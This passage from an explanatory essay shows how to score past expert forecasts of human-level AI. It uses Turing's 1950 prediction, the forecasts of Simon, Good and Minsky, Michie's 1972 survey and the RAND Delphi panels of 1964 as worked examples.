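# Past expert forecasts of human-level AI, mind uploading and space settlement: their methods and accuracy

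## What makes a forecast scorable

Technological forecasting is the practice of stating in advance what machines will be able to do, and by when. Since 1950, mathematicians, engineers, physicists and professional futurists have forecast when machines would reach human-level intelligence, when human minds would be copied into computers, and when people would live permanently off Earth. Some reasoned from the speed of computer hardware, some from engineering designs or government programmes, and some just filled in a questionnaire. Many of their dates have now passed. Whether a forecaster was right depends on exactly what he or she forecast and on the scoring rule, so both need settling before any forecast is scored.

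### Three targets, loose and strict

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can do. On a loose reading, a machine qualifies once it matches people at one activity that seems to require general intelligence, traditionally conversation. On a strict reading, it must match them across the whole range, including unfamiliar work that it has to learn as it goes. Machines may meet the loose standard decades before they meet the strict one, so a forecast made with the loose standard in mind can look badly wrong to a reader who applies the strict one.

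Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Its technical route is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain from a scan of its structure. Loosely, an emulation succeeds when the simulation of some human brain behaves as human brains generally do. Strictly, it must reproduce the person who supplied the brain, memories and habits included, so the scan has to capture whatever physical detail stores them. The strict version therefore cannot come first. (Whether the copy would *be* that person is a further question, and no date will settle it.)

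Space settlement means people living off Earth permanently. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, which satisfies a loose forecast of "a permanent human presence in space", but every crew member goes home after a tour of duty. A strict forecast requires residents who stay, and the strictest requires a community that raises children and can survive without supply ships. Off-Earth economic activity, meaning production or paid work done in space or on other bodies, also needs a precise definition, because it began in the 1960s if communications satellites count but has yet to begin if the forecast requires mines on the Moon.

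### The parts of a dated forecast

A scorable forecast has an event, a date and, often, conditions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, separated forecasts that give a date from scenarios, which have the form "if A, then B will happen", and from plans, which predict success if somebody carries them out. Conditions matter for scoring. Suppose an engineer forecasts a lunar base fifteen years after the budget doubles. If the budget never doubles, the forecast is untested, and it would be a mistake to score it as wrong.

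Defining the event is harder. Armstrong and Sotala consider the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 testable as worded. But to test the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, the reader must first work out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting from each vague claim the part that observation could contradict, and they warn against using the exercise to strengthen claims one likes or weaken claims one dislikes.

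The date may be a single year or a distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The forecast's horizon is the number of years from when it is made to that date. For one person's distribution, the median date is the year by which that person puts the chance at 50%. For a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. Suppose seven experts answer 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2030 and "never". The median date is 2000, and the quartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 1985 to 2030. An average can't be calculated when one of the answers is "never", which is a good reason for surveys to report medians.

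Armstrong and Sotala gave each of the 95 dated AI forecasts in their collection one median date so they could compare forecasts made in different formats. This allows all the forecasts to be plotted on one chart, but it discards how sure each forecaster was.

Some forecasts remain unresolved, usually because their date has not yet come. For others, the date has passed, but the wording does not make clear whether the event took place. A question can even change while experts are answering it, as did one about machines and IQ tests that the RAND Corporation put to its panels in the 1960s.

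### Four ways to score

The simplest rule counts a forecast as a hit if the event happened by the forecast date and as a miss otherwise. Anyone can apply it, and it yields a hit rate, the share of a set of forecasts judged to have come true on time. But it is crude because it ignores how late the event was. If a forecaster names the year 2000, arrival in 2001 and arrival in 2100 are equally misses.

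Measuring the error in years fixes this. A ten-year error is more serious in a forecast made five years ahead than in one made fifty years ahead, so it helps to report the error and the horizon together. If the event still hasn't happened, only the minimum error is known, and it grows each year. For example, a forecast of a permanent Moon base by 1990 is off by at least 36 years.

Many forecasts combine too many claims, or are worded too loosely, for either rule to apply. Judges can instead rate them on a scale from true through partly true to false. A lenient panel and a strict one can get quite different hit rates from the same list, so a careful study uses several judges who work independently and reports how much they disagreed.

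Forecasts that carry probabilities allow a test of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about three in ten occur. The usual summary measure is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 60% and 20% to two events that do not. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their average is about 0.14. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score measures more than calibration. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of ten events, three of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.21,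 because the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

### A worked example: Turing's forecast of 1950

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known forecast in the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman, hidden from an interrogator, answer typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

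Turing's forecast comes later in the paper and sets a lower bar. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine must therefore fool at least 30% of average interrogators. The 70% is a limit on the interrogator's success rate, not a measure of Turing's confidence in his forecast. *Who are you?* (2026), a later paper on imitation games, is one of several works to stress that the figure was part of a prediction and never Turing's standard for thinking. Armstrong and Sotala cite the forecast once as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and, a page later, as the much stronger claim that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.

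Turing's forecast of computer storage was correct. He measured storage as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, or what engineers now call bits. The Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000 bits, so he expected growth by a factor of roughly 6,000, to a billion bits. That is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer sold in 2000 had about that much working memory and a far larger disk.

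Scored as a hit or miss, Turing's forecast about conversation failed. By the end of the century, entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, had come nowhere near his standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019 without awarding its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges.

The strongest evidence of how late it was comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a March 2025 preprint whose peer-reviewed version appeared the next year. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. All the language models received a short instruction to seem human and some background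 information. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Chosen as the human | Interrogator correct | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% | Yes |
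| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% | No |

The study's pass mark was 50%, which only the two models given personas reached. The threshold in Turing's forecast was lower, at 30%. In the pooled results, the same two models passed it without personas, though both narrowly missed it among the undergraduates alone. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within seven points of it, which suggests that the threshold is undemanding.

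So the error is about 25 years on a horizon of 50, though one can argue for less by counting an earlier test. In 2014 the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organisers treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark. This is a sound objection to the claim that the machine could think, but it doesn't affect how the prediction is scored. Their other objection does weaken the 2014 result as a test of the prediction, because the chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which led people to excuse its poor conversation. In 2023 players of the online game "Human or Not?" identified chatbots correctly only 60% of the time, but they had two minutes instead of five and no human to compare with the chatbot. Jones, Rathi and colleagues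 (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, allowed the full five minutes, again with a single partner, and their participants judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. The 2025 three-party test is the earliest of these that keeps close to Turing's conditions under experimental control.

Temtsin and colleagues deny that any machine has passed. They ran the game in person with no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. When they ran the original version, with a man imitating a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37, so the machine did far worse than the man. They suspect that five-minute limits made the machines in earlier studies look better. Time alone seems a poor explanation, because when Jones and Bergen (2026) extended the game to fifteen minutes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, interrogators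 still chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games. Much of the gap may be due to Temtsin and colleagues' older model and stiffer prompt, which told it to use formal language, among other things. Turing's forecast specified five minutes. The untimed game tests his original question of whether machines can think, and the experiments conflict on that question.

The other two scoring methods add less. Turing gave no probability, so a Brier score requires a guess at what "I believe" meant. The penalty for the missed date is 0.36 if it meant 60% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. A single forecast cannot show calibration. A panel could rate his companion forecast, that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". People did say in 2000 that a chess computer was thinking about its move, but raters would disagree about whether they meant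 it literally.

Turing's storage figure could also mean that 10⁹ bits would be enough. The machines that succeeded don't support that claim. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at the usual sixteen bits each take up about 6,500 times as much storage. A much smaller program might conceivably succeed, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

Machines reached the human level in 2025 by the loose standard of short conversation, but it is less clear that this standard measures intelligence. Only about 12% of the games in the five-minute studies included questions of knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

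It is disputed whether AI has met the strict standard. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man offered a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The evidence it sets out is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software connecting it to the test, and the test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

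Australian specialists contested OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and thinks current systems still lack continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Nobody has yet shown that a machine can do the full range of a person's intellectual work. If the definition requires that, a scorer in late 2026 should count forecasts of human-level AI by an earlier year as misses, but note that some well-placed people would dispute this for forecasts that named the last year or so.

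### Which forecasts get scored

Even a fair rule gives a misleading answer when the sample is unrepresentative. People are more likely to remember an engineer who promised thinking machines within a decade than a colleague who declined to guess, so a collection of famous quotations will contain too many bold claims, along with a few lucky ones that admirers kept repeating. For example, Turing's fifty-year forecast is far better known than the one he made in a BBC discussion, which the Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* dates to January 1952. There, as Temtsin and colleagues recall, he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass his test. A systematic literature search, like the one behind Armstrong and Sotala's collection, reduces this bias but still misses forecasts that nobody wrote down.

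Long horizons also distort the sample, because at first only the forecasts of early arrival can be scored. Suppose that in 2000 five people forecast human-level AI by 2020 and five more forecast it by 2050. A scorer in 2026 who uses the strict definition finds five misses and no hits, since the 2050 forecasts cannot be scored yet, and may conclude that the whole group forecast badly. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the same ten people will have a hit rate of one half.

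## The AI founders' estimates, 1950 to 1973

Turing made his forecast in 1950, before there were any AI programs. By 1957 there were a handful, and the researchers who wrote them had begun making dated forecasts. They had no model of progress and no survey to consult. They saw machines doing a few things that had seemed to need intelligence, noticed how quickly those successes had come, and assumed that the remaining problems would be solved at the same pace.

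This argument from first successes depends on two premises. The first is that a machine that masters the early tasks, chiefly chess and theorem-proving, has most of what intelligence requires. The second is that the later steps are no harder than the early ones. The founders seldom stated these premises, but their predicted dates make little sense without them.

### Simon: ten years, then twenty

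The most famous dates come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a paper by the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. Simon delivered it as a banquet address to American operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Until then, operations research had dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Simon discussed problems where the goal is vague or no procedure exists, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. People approach these problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to, and Simon claimed that computers could now do the same.

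Simon's evidence was a list of programs, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length. One had learned to tell a letter O from a letter A. Another, by Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several could play basic chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

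He based four predictions for the next ten years on these programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

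The chess forecast is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, so the error was three times the forecast's ten-year horizon. The music forecast is harder to score because it depends on the meaning of "considerable". Simon told the same audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's compositions "aesthetically interesting", so the forecast only required computer music to go from "interesting" to "considerable" aesthetic value in ten years.

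At least one contemporary thought the chess date absurd. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a man who had read the articles on Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was recalling this long afterwards and dates the speech to 1956, so his account is weak evidence of what people thought at the time. Still, knowledge of chess may have been a better qualification for judging this forecast than knowledge of the program.

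In the same address, Simon also forecast something like human-level AI, but gave no date. He said that "in a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the remark sounds as if Simon expected this within the next few decades, but finds its meaning unclear.

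In his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this sentence but usually leave out the next one, in which he turned to economics. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, takes comparative advantage to be the principle of Simon's whole essay.

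Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at all of it. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches in an hour, while a person can process one invoice or dig one trench. In the time the machine takes to dig a trench, it could process 50 invoices. The person could process only one in the time they take, so the two get more done if the person digs. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which their disadvantage was smallest: some manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some non-routine problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting the customer face to face.

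Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. That seems too generous. Comparative advantage determines who does a job when both a person and a machine could do it, so it doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim had failed by 1980. The passage does make Simon look better as a forecaster of employment, since people were still driving earth-movers and serving customers in 1980.

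### Good's receding date

The British mathematician I. J. Good was unusual among the founders in giving a date four times in eleven years. He gave the first in a research lecture for IBM, which he published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build "a really useful artificial brain" within the next hundred years. If so, his guess, as Muehlhauser quotes it, was that it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years.

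| Forecast made | Machine | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | One able to design its successor and set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | "Ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | More probable than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

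Good set out his reasoning most fully in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He concluded that most of the work of building an intelligent machine must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. A builder could then get from the lizard to the baby "at many times the expense", he thought, because the lizard is handicapped mainly by its small brain. A small percentage added to the cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

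This is the boldest form of the premise about later steps, since Good assumes the hard part comes first. Good supported his cost estimate better than his date. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way, based on the human cortex having some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites. He gave no derivation for 1978, which he offered only "for what it is worth". He also warned that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might reach a limit well below the level of gifted people. In an endnote he passed on a colleague's warning that experiments with small artificial neural networks could be misleading, as small models sometimes are in mechanical engineering.

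Good's central date for an ultraintelligent machine moved from 1978 in his 1962 forecast to 1994 in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), a shift of sixteen years in eight. His 1965 forecast, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is harder to place in the series. He wrote that the machine would probably come before 2000, which is consistent with expecting it in 1978, and the paper grew out of talks he had been giving since October 1962, shortly after the 1978 guess appeared. The 1970 forecast is clearly later than the first. Its range ended in 2004, and no ultraintelligent machine had been built by then.

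### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016. Because he said "may", the statement was not strictly wrong, but it was plainly optimistic. In 1967 he was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997, and it did not.

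In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much more extreme forecast to Minsky. He wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him, "with quiet certitude", to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years.

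The quotation should not count as a forecast by Minsky, who denied having said it. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. These are the recollections of people whom the article embarrassed, and Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal, but the article itself contains errors that can be checked. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could roam the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The predicted date also fits poorly with the "generation" that Minsky had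 given in print three years earlier.

### What came after the first successes

The founders had some reason to be impressed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play far better than Samuel did, which disproved the cliché that a computer gives back only what its programmer puts in. But they misjudged what such successes meant. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the early researchers, and the historian Pamela McCorduck later recalled the belief that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior".

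By the early 1970s, people in the field knew that everyday physical tasks were harder for machines than they looked. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, discussed the mistake in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Amateurs can see that grandmaster chess is deep because they play it badly, but everyone is skilled at walking around a room or fitting one object into another. People practise these skills for most of their waking lives, lose sight of how much they know, and conclude that the tasks are simple. Michie called work on robots "a swift and certain cure" for this mistake. He compared the computer that steered Apollo to the Moon with a machine that could go to the tobacconist's and back. Apollo's programmers could prepare a routine for every probable situation because the computer's world obeyed a few equations. A machine going to the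 tobacconist's might find the stairs blocked, the door locked or the weather foul.

Researchers learned the same lesson from machine translation, at greater expense. Early programmers had assumed that a machine could translate a text without understanding what it was about. Michie borrowed a counterexample from Terry Winograd, whose program held typed conversations in English. In one sentence, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence. In another, the councilmen refuse because "they" advocated revolution. Any reader knows that "they" are the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, but the grammar is identical, and the knowledge needed to tell them apart covers most of social and political life. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to,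 and the US government cancelled its funding for such projects.

Deep Blue completed the refutation in 1997, when it beat the best chess player in the world but could do nothing else. It also ran on much faster hardware than Simon had, so the pace of the 1950s was not enough even for the one task he dated precisely. The founders had tended to see programming as the obstacle. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", although he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

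The premise that later steps are no harder fails because of the combinatorial explosion, which Michie called the natural enemy of the AI researcher. A program that looks ahead must consider each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. With thirty moves available at each turn, looking one move further for each side multiplies the work by 900. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one, and researchers cannot tell this from its success on the small one.

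Michie's best illustration was a puzzle by John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard. A program that tries arrangements one after another has too many to get through, especially on a larger board. A person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining squares on a board of any even size. Nobody in 1973 knew how to write a program that would find this approach by itself.

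Programmers could supply such knowledge by hand, and it worked. DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds, used stored chemical theory and a mass spectrum to narrow 11,428,365 possible structures for one ether to 22,366. Nuclear magnetic resonance data then left a single candidate. But the chemical knowledge did not help with language or chess. Each new field needed its own experts and rules, so success in one did little to speed progress in the next.

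### Dreyfus and the reply

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, argued that AI researchers were wrong to infer continued progress from early success. In game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, he wrote, quick early results had given way to unexpected difficulty. He thought this was because people do not think the way the programs did. A chess player notices that part of the board looks important and calculates only there, rather than working through thousands of continuations. People also tolerate ambiguity, use the situation to settle what a word means, and tell what is essential in a problem before they begin to solve it. Dreyfus held that a machine following explicit rules could not gain these abilities from more rules.

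The founders and their allies mostly ignored Dreyfus. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, answered in 1968 with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, which accused him of misunderstanding the work he criticised. When MIT's program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, AI researchers treated the game as a rebuttal, although his report had described how badly programs played at the time, and its argument did not depend on them never improving. Histories of the field still disagree about him. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he thought Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, and that the replies often misstated his claims. Muehlhauser concedes that he cannot read the report as someone in 1965 would have.

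Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant one programmed with the explicit, symbolic methods of his day. This was a serious slip, because some of those claims, taken literally, are false now that language models can do those things on digital computers. He also gave no dates, so he made no forecast that can be scored.

McCarthy had already made a stronger reply to a different sceptic. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of current programs. McCarthy objected that this picture was "static" because it took computers as they were and ignored how quickly practice was changing. That is a good answer to someone who says "never", but it does not support a date. If success depends on methods that nobody has invented, the speed of progress with existing methods is weak evidence of when it will come. When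 Minsky offered a few bets on what machines would eventually do, Pierce pointed to the missing date, asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, sat on the same panel and had gone further in describing what was missing. He suggested that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components carry out a function together and no single part has an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons "within the next decade or two", and that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Those expectations have proved far more accurate than Simon's. Shannon was also an insider, having attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field began.

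McCarthy eventually stopped predicting a date. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was telling a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser could find no earlier source for the remark, but McCarthy had made it almost word for word in a letter to Michie from Stanford University on 21 April 1972. He wrote that human-level AI "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five", because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made and the fundamental problems were probably still unidentified. The forecast can't be shown to be too optimistic before 2472, but it reflected how little early successes revealed about timing more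 accurately than anything Simon or Good wrote.

### The survey of 1972

McCarthy was writing about a conference on the social effects of machine intelligence that Michie was organising for that June at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. The historian Rosamund Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. One question asked when machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" would arrive, on a scale from five to fifty years. Michie then gave the same survey to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He also asked about industrial benefits, the exchange of ideas with brain research, and the risk that machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered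 that last question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

This is the earliest known survey of AI researchers on when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser reports the answers in three bands:

| Years until human-level AI | Share of answers | Dates implied | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong on the strict definition |
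| More than 50 | 42% | After 2022 | Still open |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

So only about a quarter of the group gave a timeline like Simon's from 1960. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at fifty years, or 2022, a longer timeline than in almost every survey taken between 1972 and 2015. She counts sixty-three answers, compared with only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in a database of public forecasts. The famous quotations are a biased sample here too, since most early AI papers did not mention dates.

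The median is imprecise because the form seems to have offered only five choices. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have ticked 50. If expectations in the middle band were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Summaries of the survey also differ. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states that almost everyone expected to wait more than 20 years, which is inconsistent with the 27%.

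Michie called the results samples of "subjective opinion" and published almost nothing about his method. He did not explain how he chose the sixty-seven or how many others he approached, and the respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. The survey specified no test for "adult human level". Simon's chess deadline had passed in 1967, and the money for machine translation had dried up by 1972, so some of the respondents may have shared his optimism in 1960 and since lost it. The survey shows that by 1972 the field was divided. For the years before that, the evidence of doubt comes from a few individuals such as Shannon and Pierce. Most of their colleagues were silent, and that silence is hard to interpret.

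## The RAND expert panels of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked a group of experts about intelligent machines before Michie did. Its study began in 1963 and was much broader than his, also covering brain-computer links, bases on the Moon and a landing on Mars. The engineer Theodore Gordon and the mathematician Olaf Helmer ran the study and published the results in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964).

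The two men approached about 150 people, and 82 responded, roughly half of whom worked for RAND or advised it. Most were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and William Pickering, who ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The panel that forecast when an intelligent machine would arrive dealt with automation in general, so this was not a survey of AI researchers.

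Gordon and Helmer's case for the exercise held even if experts were not good forecasters. Governments already planned schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, so they were relying, at least implicitly, on guesses about future technology. No theory could predict when technologies would arrive, and it seemed better to collect the guesses methodically from people who knew the subject. These forecasts would be reliable only if people who know a technology can tell how fast it will develop, and if reading each other's reasons improves their estimates. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the first assumption fails for unexpected breakthroughs, which a study like theirs could not uncover.

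### Four questionnaires

The panels used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds that lets anonymous experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Dayé (2018) traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND were testing how well groups of experts could predict. The method was meant to let experts exchange reasons, as they would in a committee, without being swayed by persuasive talkers or feeling reluctant to abandon opinions they had defended in front of colleagues.

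Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the science panel listed inventions and discoveries that seemed urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items.

In the second questionnaire, the experts estimated how likely each event was to happen in each of several periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the event a 50% chance. For example, if an expert gave an event a 40% chance of happening by 1986 and a further 30% chance between 1986 and 1997, the 50% mark would fall a third of the way through the second period, in late 1989. The published date for each event is the median of these years across the panel, which does not imply that any expert thought the event likely to happen much earlier.

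The experts already agreed fairly well on ten of the 49 items, so in the third questionnaire Gordon and Helmer stated the consensus and invited objections. They pursued 17 of the other items, rewording some that seemed ambiguous. They now asked directly for the 50% year and the 90% year, and experts whose 50% year fell well before or well after the middle of the group had to explain why. The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and asked for both years again.

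Median forecasts could change greatly between rounds. For drugs that alter personality, the science panel's median was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. But the question also changed, from "popular use" of such drugs to the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. The median for correcting hereditary defects by altering genes changed less, moving from 1993 to 2000 and staying there.

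### The machine with an IQ above 150

The question about intelligent machines changed even more. In the second round, the automation panel estimated when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". The upper quartile of its answers was "never". The science panel answered the same question and agreed that this was decades away, if it ever happened.

In the third round, Gordon and Helmer asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median forecast was now 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed from 40 years to 16 (1984 to 2000).

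Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because other things changed at the same time. Gordon and Helmer told the panel in the fourth questionnaire that a minority expected the machine within twenty years, on the grounds that researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. This may have led some panelists to give earlier dates. The panel's membership also changed. Fifteen people returned the third questionnaire and 19 the fourth, and only 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four.

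The new wording also made the forecast easier to score but less important. It replaced a machine that is the most significant intelligence on Earth, and so past the human level, with one that gets a high test score. Such a machine may still be unable to learn a job, so the final median of 1990 is not strictly a forecast of human-level AI. This may explain some of the gap between the automation panel's median of 26 years ahead and the median of 50 years among the computer scientists Michie questioned in 1972.

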